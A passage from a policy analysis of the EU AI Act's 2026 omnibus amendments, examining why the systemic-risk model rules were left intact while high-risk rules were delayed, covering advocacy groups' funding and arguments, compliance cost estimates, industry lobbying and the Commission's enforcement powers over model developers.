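Despite its hostility, Austria thought some of the proposed powers were too weak. It objected to information requests that companies could decline, and it feared that allowing companies to settle cases by offering commitments would limit the AI Office's freedom to act. It also wanted the AI Office to meet the same standards of independence, impartiality and resources as national authorities.

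The Netherlands proposed amending Article 101 to add fines for AI systems under the AI Office's supervision, up to 7% of turnover or €35 million for banned practices, while leaving the maximum fines for model developers unchanged. The Dutch argued that penalties are too important to leave to a later implementing act, and Estonia made a similar argument about the AI Office's powers in general. The final law gave them much of what they wanted by spelling out the powers over AI systems in its own text, but it left Article 101 unchanged.

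These disputes were over by the time the Council adopted the law on 29 June. According to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026), ministers for employment, social policy, health and consumer affairs adopted it at a meeting five days after national ambassadors approved the file.

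## How AI safety advocates argued within the competitiveness agenda

Neither of Parliament's rapporteurs publicly defended Article 55 when they presented the omnibus deal. Much of the public case for the article came from a few non-profits working on the dangers of advanced AI. In 2023 some of them had asked for stricter rules than the negotiators were considering. By 2025 they were defending an existing law against companies and governments that believed it slowed growth, and they relied more on economic arguments.

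### The organisations and their money

The Future Society, based in Boston, has worked on the AI Act since before ChatGPT prompted debate over the model rules. LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024) reproduces the group's entry in the EU's lobbying register, in which it declared a budget of just under €2 million for 2023 and four people doing the work of two full-time lobbyists. Five donors supplied more than 95% of the money. The largest, DALHAP Investments, gave €750,000. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave €365,000, so one of the best-known defenders of the model rules was partly funding another.

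FLI is also American. According to Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute* (2026), it spent €446,619 on EU advocacy in 2024, including salaries and fees for the consultancy Dentons Global Advisors. NEWS.am, summarising a Politico article, said FLI was backed by Elon Musk and had influenced some of the most controversial parts of the Act. Musk's company xAI now has to comply with those parts.

SaferAI, founded in Paris in 2023, rates how well AI companies manage risk and took part in drafting the code of practice. It judges companies on their openness, but Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, reports that SaferAI has several institutional and private funders from the AI safety field and can't publish a full list of them.

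The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, calls itself "entirely philanthropically funded". This is not quite right, because its *Our funding* page lists ARIA, a British government research agency, alongside funders such as the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. CFG has announced that it is moving its work on advanced AI into a new foundation called Arq. Some of this work is small. One of CFG's grants, for AI scenarios aimed at EU policymakers, was $30,000 (Manifund, *AI scenarios for EU policymakers*).

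Pour Demain, a think tank originally from Switzerland, also worked on the code. ControlAI has concentrated elsewhere, and Andrea (2026), in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*, counted 279 lawmakers it had briefed by March 2026, mainly in Britain, Canada, the United States and Germany. In Germany, ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* calls for an international ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), which is a different cause from defending Article 55.

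Advocates' dependence on American donors is a political weakness in a debate about European sovereignty. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work formerly called Open Philanthropy, has said that groups working on European policy benefit from "identifiably European funders". But the technology industry spends far more, at €151 million a year on EU lobbying, according to a study by the watchdogs Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl cited by Energy Daily. That is more than 300 times what FLI spent, although it covers all digital policy and not only AI.

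### From asking for more to defending what exists

AI safety advocates were making an economic case for the model rules before the EU's competitiveness programme began. As the final negotiations approached in December 2023, The Future Society published an estimate of what the rules would cost developers and concluded that Europe could afford stricter duties than those under discussion, starting with models trained using 10^24 operations. The negotiators set the threshold at 10^25.

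In July 2025, *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* (Caroli and Uuk, 2025) made a much more modest request, asking only that the Commission apply the agreed rules on schedule. Risto Uuk heads EU policy at FLI, and Laura Caroli spent ten years advising Brando Benifei, one of the two members who led Parliament's work on the original Act. They wrote about legal certainty, investment and fairness to companies that had prepared early, and did not mention engineered pandemics or loss of control.

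Other advocates kept warning of those dangers, using the economic arguments to supplement the older ones rather than replace them. In September 2025 Benifei and the German Green Sergey Lagodinsky signed an international call for "red lines" on AI, whose signatories warned of engineered pandemics and loss of human control. Euronews reported that the other signatories included ten Nobel laureates and Enrico Letta, the former Italian prime minister. In February 2026 the campaign group PauseAI brought the computer scientist Stuart Russell to the European Parliament, where he said the world was "on a trajectory towards a loss of control", according to PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*.

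### A handful of large companies

Caroli and Uuk stressed that only "a handful of companies" would face the strictest rules. Many of them had already published safety frameworks under commitments they made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Even the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' association, had acknowledged that the code largely matched industry practice.

The small number of companies covered is a good answer to the complaint that Article 55 burdens ordinary European businesses. But that number may not stay small, because the experts who wrote the code's safety chapter expected hundreds of models to cross the threshold within a few years. CCIA Europe drew on this weakness in November 2025 when it criticised the omnibus for not raising an "outdated compute threshold", Euronews reported. Anyone who defends the rules because they cover few companies has some reason to accept a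 higher threshold as computing gets cheaper.

### What compliance would cost

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) is the best-documented cost estimate from an advocacy group. It covers the cost of complying with Article 28b, Parliament's June 2023 version of the model rules, because that was the strictest version under consideration.

For a model trained with 10^24 operations, The Future Society assumed that a developer would need five extra staff for three months to run internal evaluations, which would cost about €362,500 at San Francisco salaries. Outside evaluation would add about €101,000, and documentation and quality management €360,000. Larger models would take longer to evaluate, but documentation and quality management would cost the same. The Future Society then compared the total with the investment needed to build the model, including the purchase of the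 chips.

| Training compute (operations) | Investment per model | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| About 2.1 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | €457 million | €1.03 million | 0.22% |
| 10^26 | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

The share falls because investment grows almost in step with computing while compliance costs barely rise.

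Some of The Future Society's assumptions make the rules look expensive. It used San Francisco salaries, which are two to three times those in Europe, and allowed for a model that fails its first outside evaluation and needs a second. But it also charged the full price of the chips to a single model, which makes the percentage look small because a company can reuse them. If a developer trained four models of 10^25 operations on the same chips, the percentage for each would rise from 0.42% to about 1.1%, which is still low.

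The larger problem is that the estimate leaves out some costs. It has no separate figure for cybersecurity, although Article 28b required it and the final code sets a demanding minimum. It also excludes the six-monthly updates and incident reports that the code later introduced, and the revenue a company loses if an evaluation delays a release. The Future Society called its calculations "back-of-the-envelope" and based them partly on interviews and on costs in other regulated industries.

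Even if the true cost were ten times the estimate, it would be only about 4% of the investment in a model at the 10^25 threshold. This supports the claim that direct compliance costs are unlikely to stop a company from building a frontier model, but it doesn't show whether delay or legal uncertainty would.

### Who bears the burden downstream

In June 2025 a group that included the Nobel laureates Daron Acemoglu and Geoffrey Hinton wrote to Ursula von der Leyen in defence of the code. According to CAIDP's *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code*, they argued that weaker rules for model developers would shift the burden of compliance "to startups and SMEs". They also said that the major developers had made their safety testing far less rigorous.

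Small businesses had made a similar argument while the Act was still under negotiation. DIGITAL SME, an alliance of small technology companies, asked in *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators* that developers of the most advanced models "carry a fair share of the burden", so that smaller companies would pay less to comply. Its members wanted to buy models that already met European requirements, and the alliance had no particular interest in catastrophic risk.

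There is some evidence of the problem they described. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a white paper based on interviews with companies, found that makers of high-risk systems had trouble getting the information they needed to comply, especially when they used open-source models. The companies' main difficulty was overlapping laws rather than the AI Act itself.

The duty to give information to downstream companies is in Article 53, which covers general-purpose models of all sizes. Article 55 helps these companies much less. A start-up selling recruitment software still needs its own documentation and quality management system, however carefully the model's developer has tested whether the model could help someone make biological weapons. The Future Society put the cost of a quality management system for a high-risk system at roughly €330,000, a figure it took from the Commission's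 2021 impact assessment. A frontier developer could easily afford that, but it is a very large sum for a start-up.

*Civil society's urgent warning* made a more precise version of the argument in March 2025. It said that if developers could choose which risks to assess, they could also decline to share information about the risks they had left out, and the companies building on their models would have to investigate these themselves. This argument applies more to harms such as discrimination, which downstream companies must deal with anyway, than to theft of the model or loss of control over it, which few of them could investigate at all.

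The benefit for liability is mostly hypothetical. An Article 55 evaluation might help a downstream company show that a defect came from the model, but the Act does not set out who must compensate an injured person, and the Commission has withdrawn its proposed AI liability directive.

### Does trust speed adoption?

Advocates also argued that businesses and the public would use AI more readily if they trusted it. The Future Society wrote in 2023 that unpredictable models could undermine trust in the single market and hold back the companies building on them. Catelijne Muller, president of the Dutch organisation ALLAI and a signatory of the letter to von der Leyen, compared regulation to a car's brakes in ALLAI's *Open Letter* (2025) and said that a true innovator designs a car that has them.

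The evidence for this argument is thin. Caroli and Uuk cite surveys in which large majorities in France, Germany and Spain wanted the Commission to go ahead with the rules as planned, but they offer no figures on business adoption. The surveys show political support, but voters who favour regulation won't necessarily buy more AI, nor will their employers.

The opposite claim, that regulation holds Europe back, is not much better supported. In DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint statement* (2023), industry groups noted that only 8% of European companies used AI and warned against heavy rules for foundation models. But adoption was already low before any such rules existed. FLI's EU AI Act Newsletter reported the argument that the Act could hardly explain Europe's lag when many of its provisions had not taken effect. This is mostly right, although investors can react to a law before it applies.

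### Evaluation as an industry

Requiring developers to test their models can create business for companies that sell testing. In 2023, The Future Society expected outside evaluation, which universities and non-profits then did, to become a mature market similar to product auditing.

Public money has begun to support AI risk assessment. In May 2025 the Commission opened a €9 million tender for help with assessing systemic risks, according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). SaferAI belongs to the consortium that won the part on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. The British government also awarded SaferAI a contract in October 2025. The government received one bid and cited the "absence of competition for technical reasons" as its justification, according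 to Find a Tender, the British procurement site.

These contracts show demand for a scarce skill but not yet a European industry. FAR.AI, which leads the consortium, and SecureBio, another member, are both American. The market that Article 55 creates may also be small. At The Future Society's highest price for an outside evaluation, about €410,000, 15 companies each submitting four models a year would together spend about €25 million annually. Prices may have risen a good deal since 2023, but advocates can't easily promise both that developers' costs will be negligible and that those costs will fund a large new industry.

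SaferAI's role also creates a conflict of interest. It helped shape the code as an advocate, and the AI Office now pays for its expertise. The overlap is hard to avoid in such a small field, but it gives SaferAI a financial interest in extensive testing.

### Security and dependence on foreign models

The rules give EU officials information about powerful models, which are mostly built outside the EU. Without them, the AI Office would have to rely on whatever American and Chinese companies chose to publish. The need for this information is probably the strongest link between the competitiveness agenda and the older safety case, because a government can worry about cyberattacks and dependence on foreign technology without having a view on superintelligence.

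In a European Parliament debate on 19 May 2026, the main political groups warned about dependence on foreign models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives* (2026). The EPP, S&D, Renew and The Left called for a dedicated European strategy.

The groups, however, wanted investment in European models. Inspecting an American model does not make Europe less dependent on it, and strict inspection could lead a company to withhold the model from Europe. The sovereignty argument can also be used against Article 55 if a European developer grows large enough to fall under the article and its government wants to protect the company. France's request for a higher threshold shows how that could happen.

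### What industry answered

Industry groups mostly did not dispute the cost estimates. They argued that unclear rules deter investment and delay product launches, effects that The Future Society's estimates do not include. RCR Wireless reported that the chief executives who asked in July 2025 for a two-year pause wanted time for both simplification and "reasonable implementation by companies".

Caroli and Uuk replied that another delay would itself create uncertainty and would penalise companies that had already prepared. Developers had known the date since the Act's publication in mid-2024, and the code was voluntary. Caroli and Uuk also noted that Arthur Mensch of Mistral, who had signed the appeal for a pause, had said three months earlier that regulation was not Europe's problem.

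The argument about early movers holds for the model rules, since several developers had already built their frameworks. It was not enough to protect the high-risk rules, though some companies had presumably prepared for those too. Small businesses treated the two sets of rules differently. The joint letter in DIGITAL SME's *Help Europe Lead in AI* called for a change to the timetable because the standards for high-risk systems would be late, not because of Article 55.

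### Safety groups and digital-rights groups

In March 2025 the AI safety groups The Future Society and Pour Demain signed the letter on the code alongside rights organisations such as ARTICLE 19 and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law. The signatories asked for discrimination and child sexual abuse material to be on the mandatory list of risks, which was not a typical AI safety demand.

In July The Future Society also signed a letter, published by the 5Rights Foundation, opposing any delay or reopening of the Act. Other signatories included Amnesty International, the consumer organisation BEUC and the digital-rights network European Digital Rights (EDRi). FLI, SaferAI, CFG, Pour Demain and ControlAI did not sign it. FLI's absence does not mean that it favoured a delay, since it made its own case the next day in Caroli and Uuk's article.

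By 2026 the camps were campaigning on different issues. In February, 60 organisations, public authorities and individuals opposed a plan to end the requirement that companies register certain systems they had judged not to be high-risk, according to EDRi's *AI Omnibus* (2026). After the provisional deal in May, nine groups asked Parliament and the Council to reject the whole omnibus. The signatories listed in Amnesty International's *EU* (2026) include EDRi, Access Now and AlgorithmWatch, but none of the six organisations that worked on advanced AI.

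The likeliest reason is that safety groups and rights groups had different things to lose. The deal delayed protections for people whom AI systems assess at work, at school or at the border, but it left Article 55 unchanged. Safety groups cared most about the rules in that article, so they had little reason to use their influence to defeat the deal. Rights groups could fairly see that as a failure of solidarity, but there is no sign of an open quarrel over it.

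EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal* (2026) objects to reopening a law before it applies, but does not discuss the systemic-risk rules. EDRi argued that the EU could push fundamental rights further into the background in the name of "competitiveness", and that companies would learn to treat implementation as another chance to weaken rules they disliked. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) called the outcome a "dangerous precedent" for future attempts to reopen EU digital law.

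EDRi directed this criticism at the EU institutions, but it also shows a risk in the safety groups' approach. If the best defence of Article 55 is that it costs little and affects few European companies, that defence weakens if costs rise or a European company crosses the threshold, even though people's right to be protected from serious harm depends on neither.

But the rights groups used economic arguments too. The signatories of the July 2025 letter called the protection of consumers and fundamental rights Europe's "real competitive advantage". BEUC's director general, Agustín Reyna, described the omnibus as deregulation "almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech", and BEUC's *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) argued that the omnibus would mostly help non-European companies. The Future Society's record suggests that an organisation can argue about costs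 and still oppose reopening the law.

### What reached official texts

Several of the advocates' arguments also appear in official documents, but that does not prove they came from the advocates. In late 2024, the Commission described the companies with systemic-risk models as "a handful", months before Caroli and Uuk used the same phrase. Caroli and Uuk may have borrowed it from the Commission, or both may have counted the same companies.

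The request for more staff is the easiest to trace. The June 2025 letter to von der Leyen asked for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit. The experts who wrote the code's safety chapter supported the same number a few weeks later, and the July 2026 law promised "adequate resources". The letter may have helped, though several governments had their own reasons for wanting a well-staffed AI Office.

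The same letter called for mandatory third-party testing, and the final code made such testing the default. But the third draft had already required it in March, so the letter at most helped to keep it in the code. The amended Article 25, which obliges suppliers of AI models to help the makers of high-risk systems, parallels the downstream argument. No public record connects that amendment to a safety group.

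Advocates had access to officials. The Future Society had five meetings about the AI Act with members of commissioners' private offices between October 2023 and June 2024, two of them in the last weeks before the December 2023 compromise. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) also lists "AI safety experts" among the contributors to the code. Developers had better access at the decisive stage, when, according to Caroli and Uuk, the Commission held workshops on the code for model providers only. The Act's Advisory Forum, the formal channel for civil society, did not yet exist in July 2025.

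## Why the model rules were spared while the high-risk rules were delayed

Politicians gave few public reasons for leaving Article 55 alone, so this explanation rests mainly on comparing the rules they changed with the rules they didn't. The high-risk rules were delayed mostly because standards were late. The model rules probably survived because they already applied, developers had a code to follow, and few European companies would have gained much from weakening them. American pressure, safety advocacy and the incidents of summer 2026 seem to have mattered less, at least to the omnibus.

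### Late standards and a finished code

Parliament and the Council's official explanation for delaying the high-risk rules is that standards were late and national authorities were appointed late (recitals 2 and 40 of the text published in the Official Journal of the European Union in July 2026). They argue that keeping the original date would have made compliance much more expensive. The model rules did not have these problems. In its proposal, the European Commission noted that the model rules were "already applicable" and listed the code of practice among the measures that had made the Act clearer.

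If readiness decided which rules were delayed, rules should have gone ahead where companies had the guidance they needed and waited where they did not. The state of the standards for the high-risk rules fits this explanation well. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the delay to the missing standards, which the Commission requested from two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, in 2023. By October 2025 the two bodies were so far behind that they adopted an "exceptional and temporary measure", described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If a draft does well enough in its consultation round, they can publish it without a final vote and leave the remaining comments for the next version.

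CEN-CENELEC announced the first finished standard in July 2026 in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Its *AI Risk Management* (2026) and *prEN 18282* show that two others were still drafts.

| Standard | Subject | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Adopted on 12 July; legal effect from 14 October |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft out for consultation in May |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft out for consultation in May; publication expected in January 2027 |

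A standard gives companies a legal presumption of compliance only after the Commission checks it and lists it in the Official Journal. For EN 18286, this took until October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). If most of the high-risk rules had applied on 2 August 2026 as planned, companies would have had only one new standard, on quality management, and it would not yet have had legal effect.

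Companies also need time to put a standard into practice. The European AI Forum, which represents start-ups, warned in its *Digital Omnibus Simplification Package* (2025) that even if the standards arrived in the first half of 2026, companies would have only a couple of months to apply them.

The Commission contributed to the problem by delaying its guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. They were due by 2 February 2026, and Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* reported that this was the second deadline the Commission had missed. Several member states had also still not chosen an enforcement authority.

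Mario Draghi's change of emphasis suggests that the code made a difference. In 2024 he cited the rules for systemic-risk models as an example of excessive caution. In *Mario Draghi in Brussels* (2025), he said that the code and the Commission's guidelines had "clarified responsibilities", and asked for a pause only in the high-risk stage. But he did not accept the whole design of the model rules. He wanted enforcement to rest on "ex post assessment" of what models can do and the risks they have demonstrated, whereas Article 55 requires developers to look for risks before anyone suffers harm.

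### What readiness doesn't explain

The model rules were not ready in July 2025 either. Pinsent Masons' *Call for delay to EU rules on GPAI models and 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reported that the code was already two months late when business leaders asked for their two-year pause. By November the model rules looked ready because the Commission had refused the pause, published the code and let the rules take effect.

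That sequence also made a delay much harder. The omnibus gave relief mostly by postponing rules, but Article 55 already applied, so the Commission would have had to suspend or rewrite it after companies had spent money on complying.

But legislators also changed a rule that was already in force. Since February 2025 the Act had required companies to make sure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough, a duty known as AI literacy. The Commission proposed to drop this duty and have governments encourage training instead. Parliament and the Council kept a weaker duty, under which companies must support training but don't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. Readiness alone can't explain why legislators changed this rule and not Article 55.

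### Who would have gained

The literacy duty affected almost every company that makes or uses AI, whereas Article 55 affects perhaps 5 to 15 developers, most of them foreign. Draghi counted 40 large foundation models from the United States in 2024, 15 from China and 3 from the EU. If politicians were mainly trying to help European business, they would probably have eased the rules that cover many European companies, whether or not those rules already applied.

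The Commission's savings estimates fit this prediction. The European Parliamentary Research Service puts the savings from changing the literacy duty at €222.75 million a year, just over half of the proposal's upper estimate of €433 million. Delaying the high-risk rules would save between €68 million and €204 million. None of the estimated savings came from lighter duties on model developers.

Low compliance costs do not explain why Article 55 was spared. In 2023, The Future Society estimated the cost at about €1 million per model at the 10^25 threshold. If 15 developers each released four such models a year, they would together pay about €60 million, close to the low end of what the Commission expected the high-risk delay to save. This figure is rough and based on an earlier version of the rules, but it suggests that the Commission could have claimed a respectable saving from cutting Article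 55. Most of that saving would have gone to companies outside Europe.

In the Commission's consultation in autumn 2025, several European business representatives asked for later dates for the high-risk rules, while smaller companies mostly asked for guidance and simpler compliance. SME United, which represents small firms, wanted the high-risk rules to wait for the standards, and telecoms groups wanted them to wait a year longer than that. A lengthy summary of these positions by Parliament's researchers does not mention the duties of model developers.

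The delay also benefits American companies that sell high-risk systems, so the division between European and foreign companies is not clear-cut. *AI Omnibus Implementation Rollbacks*, by the British think tank BISI, concludes that the changes favour both large technology companies and heavy industry. Many European companies still wanted the delay, which is what matters for this explanation.

### How machinery makers won their own exemption

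The European machinery industry wanted more than a delay, and it succeeded. The Commission had not proposed a special arrangement for the sector in November 2025, but by May 2026 Parliament and the Council had agreed to move machinery out of most of the AI Act.

The German machinery association VDMA had campaigned to move machinery from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I, which lists product laws. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A, while products in Section B mostly follow the rules of their own sector. VDMA said it would rather keep the original text than accept a complicated half-measure.

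Chancellor Friedrich Merz told German chief executives in April that he would push to ease the EU's AI rules for industry, according to IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*. VDMA welcomed his support and called the omnibus the "last chance" to prevent double regulation, plasticportal.eu's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy* reported. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal May 2026* (2026) also credits lobbying by Siemens and ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making equipment.

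The chief executives of both companies were among those who asked in July 2025 for a two-year pause, according to Euronews. That pause would also have covered the model rules, but by 2026 the two companies' reported lobbying was about machinery.

Parliament and the Council justified this exemption by pointing to overlap between the AI Act and the machinery law, which is a reasonable concern. Late standards can't explain the exemption, since the delay to 2028 would have dealt with those. The Commission must still add equivalent safety requirements for AI to the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

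The treatment of medical devices is hard to explain by the interests of European industry alone. DIGITALEUROPE said the machinery deal would save a typical small manufacturer up to €600,000 in duplicated costs in the first year. But it complained that legislators had left out medical technology, even though 95% of European companies in the field are small or growing firms. Medical technology companies got only the prospect of relief. By August 2027 the Commission must identify requirements of the AI Act that it can limit because product laws, such as the one on medical devices, already give equivalent protection.

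Being European and having many small firms was therefore not enough to win an industry an exemption. The clearest difference is that the German chancellor backed the machinery makers, although medical devices may also have seemed too sensitive to exempt.

Leaving the model rules out of the Commission's proposal did not guarantee their safety, since Parliament and the Council were willing to add a major change of their own. But nobody with comparable influence made changing the model rules a priority. France asked for a higher threshold, but Germany, its ally in 2023, was concentrating on industrial AI. CCIA Europe had also criticised the threshold, but its members include Amazon, Apple, Google, Intel and Meta, so it was a poor substitute for a lobby representing European industry.

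### One supervisor in Brussels

Parts of the omnibus gave EU officials more power. The Commission presented this as simplification, since a company that answers to one authority doesn't have to deal with 27. The law firm Taylor Wessing also sees a lesson from the GDPR, under which a few national authorities ended up policing the largest technology companies for the whole EU.

On this view, the model rules survived because the Commission alone already enforced them, so there was nothing to simplify. This explains why the Commission kept enforcement, but does little to explain why the duties stayed the same, since a single supervisor can enforce light duties as easily as heavy ones.

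Supervision by the AI Office did not spare the high-risk rules from delay. The rules for recruitment tools, for example, now start in December 2027 whether the AI Office or a national authority supervises the maker.

Central supervision was not a large source of savings. The literacy change, the high-risk delay and relief for mid-sized companies account for about €429 million of the €433 million in the Commission's upper estimate. The remaining €4 million or so comes from central supervision and all the other measures whose savings were estimated.

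### Did Europe refuse to yield to Washington?

The American government had attacked the code of practice in April 2025, and most of the companies under Article 55 are American. Cutting their duties a few months later could have looked like giving in to Washington. If this concern decided the outcome, the EU would probably have protected the laws that Washington criticised most.

The Commission did not always shield rules that American officials criticised. JD Vance had also attacked the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, in Paris, yet the Commission proposed to amend it on the same day as it proposed the AI omnibus. European companies wanted changes to the GDPR as well, and Draghi called its "radical simplification" one of their clearest demands. Demand from European companies is therefore a better predictor than American criticism of which rules the Commission reopened.

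The EU also gave way on trade. Draghi said that dependence on the United States for defence was one of the reasons given for accepting a deal "largely on American terms".

The omnibus gave American developers some relief by allowing extra time to mark the output of systems already on the market. CCIA Europe had asked for 12 months, and the final law allowed four. The association also asked for fixed starting dates for the high-risk rules, and the law uses the dates it suggested. Its request may not have been the reason, since Council of the EU documents show that governments such as Ireland's wanted fixed dates for legal certainty.

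People could also use the sovereignty argument for different aims. BDI, Germany's main industry federation, used it in *AI Act Omnibus* to support industrial AI, arguing that Europe becomes more independent by building and using its own technology.

Concern about appearances may still have discouraged some politicians from changing Article 55. The recitals do not mention American pressure, but Parliament and the Council would hardly have written such a reason into a law. It is difficult to give this explanation much weight without private records.

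### Frontier AI and the timing of the decisions

The alarming incidents involving frontier models in summer 2026 cannot explain the main decisions to spare the model rules, because those decisions came earlier. The Commission published its proposal in November 2025, and negotiators reached their deal by 7 May 2026. Parliament debated dependence on models such as Anthropic's Mythos 12 days later.

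Worry about advanced AI was older than the incidents and may have made some legislators more cautious. But in the omnibus they added no new duty for frontier developers and did not cite new model capabilities as a reason for keeping the old ones. Legislators could evidently respond to a new danger within four months. The November proposal contained no ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of real people, but by March both the Council and Parliament wanted one, and in the final law they explained it by the spread of "nudification" apps.

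The incidents better explain what happened afterwards. Once the deal was reached, a new fight over Article 55 could have delayed the law past the August deadline. After the summer, anyone who wanted lighter duties would also have had to explain why the EU should apply less scrutiny to models that had just caused alarm. This probably helped prevent the duties from being renegotiated in late 2026, though it played no part in the Commission's original choice.

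### How much advocates can claim

The Commission's November 2025 text contained no threat to the model rules, so it is not evidence that advocacy saved them. Safety groups may have persuaded officials not to include such a threat, but the text would be the same if officials had never considered one.

The high-risk rules also had many defenders. Shortly before the proposal, civil-society groups and trade unions called for an immediate halt to any reopening of the AI Act and other digital laws. Their numbers and public letters were not enough to stop the delay when a large group of companies had a practical complaint about missing standards.

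They had more success opposing the plan to stop requiring registration of systems that companies had judged not to be high-risk. The EU's data protection authorities, the doctors' federation CPME and the European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU institutions, also objected to it. Parliament and the Council kept registration in a simpler form. Advocacy seems to have worked because official bodies took the same side and restoring the requirement cost companies very little. The Commission had expected most of its savings to come from other measures.

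Safety advocates may have had their main effect indirectly, while experts were still writing the code. They helped defend it when companies wanted a pause, and the code, finished on time, later became the best reason to leave the model rules alone. But the Commission had its own reasons for finishing the code, so the size of the advocates' effect is uncertain.

### Left for later, or already softened

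A more sceptical view is that the model rules were spared to avoid a political dispute rather than on merit. In *Digital omnibus on AI*, the law firm CMS argued that the Commission had avoided reopening the political compromises behind the Act. Delaying the high-risk rules left their content mostly intact, whereas changing Article 55 would have revived the dispute of 2023, so even politicians who disliked the model rules had a reason to wait.

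They could also raise the matter in the "fitness check", a review of how all the EU's digital rules work together. The Commission described its November package as only the first step in simplifying digital law. The fitness check is the second, and its public consultation ran until 11 March 2026. This second step makes the decision to spare the model rules look less like an endorsement of Article 55. It does not prove that the Commission plans to weaken the article, since a review can end with no change.

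Officials may also have softened the rules already through the code and guidelines, which would have made an amendment less urgent. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) gives the example of ESM3, a protein-design model that could also make it easier to develop biological weapons. The paper finds that the systemic-risk rules do not seem to cover ESM3, partly because the Act is ambiguous and partly because the Commission interprets it narrowly in its guidelines. The guidelines' rule of thumb is whether a model generates text, speech, images or video, so a specialised biological model can easily fall outside the rules.

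Softer guidance probably reduced the pressure from companies that signed the code. The timing fits, because the Commission published the guidelines and the final code four months before the omnibus. The experts had also dropped some demands that companies disliked, though they kept the main ones and Meta still refused to sign. France, at least, was not satisfied, and in February 2026 it still asked for a threshold ten times as high.

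## What the Commission can do to a model developer since August 2026

The omnibus left the Commission's powers over model developers unchanged, and they took effect on schedule on 2 August 2026. Under Articles 88 to 94 and Article 101, which Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act reproduces, the Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, order changes and impose fines. It cannot search a developer's offices under these articles, although it can do that when it investigates a chatbot.

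Article 88 makes the Commission solely responsible for enforcing the model rules and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. National authorities can only ask the Commission to act. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds procedural rules for testing models and imposing fines. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

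A hypothetical case shows how the Commission's powers work together. A developer with an annual turnover of €20 billion sells access to a systemic-risk model. A start-up builds a programming assistant on the model and discovers that a simple trick makes it write working attack software. The start-up suspects that the developer has not reduced the risk of cyberattacks as Article 55 requires.

### Complaints and alerts

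Article 89 allows the AI Office to monitor developers and gives downstream companies the right to complain about them. A complaint must describe the facts, name the provisions the company thinks the developer has broken and explain why. The AI Office has opened a channel for these complaints, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

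Members of the public have no equivalent right. The AI Office's general complaint tool covers companies that make AI systems, not model developers as such. People who work with a developer can use a separate whistleblower tool that covers models. The experts who wrote the code's safety chapter had asked for a channel like this.

A case can also start with the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts. Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk category. The second ground could matter for distilled models that stay under the 10^25 threshold. The Commission doesn't have to act on an alert, but it must inform the AI Board before it does.

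Panel members must be independent of all AI developers and publish a declaration of their interests. In March 2025, the Commission adopted rules for setting up the panel, but the panel first met only shortly before enforcement began.

### Talks and requests for information

The AI Office would probably begin by talking to the developer. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls "technical compliance dialogues" the first tool of choice and reserves the formal powers for cases where the dialogues are not enough. The AI Office had held such dialogues for a year before August 2026 and planned to intensify them.

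The Act also lets the AI Office hold a "structured dialogue" with a developer before it requests information, access to a model or corrective measures. This is sensible when officials know much less about a model than its developer does. But Articles 91 to 93 don't require the Commission to publish what the two sides discussed, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a dialogue is productive or stalled.

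If the talks fail, the Commission can send a request for information under Article 91. It can ask for the documents that Articles 53 and 55 require the developer to keep, and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. In the invented case, it might ask for the results of all cyber tests, the instructions given to the testers and the minutes of the meeting that approved the release. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline.

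Under Article 91, a model developer "shall supply" what the Commission asks for, whereas a company may decline some of the AI Office's requests about chatbots. The developer can answer through its lawyers but remains responsible if they leave something out. The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

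### Testing the model

Article 92 allows the AI Office, after consulting the AI Board, to run its own evaluation of a model. The Office can do this to assess compliance when the developer's documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk. The start-up's discovery could justify an evaluation on either ground, especially if the developer's own tests had not found the trick.

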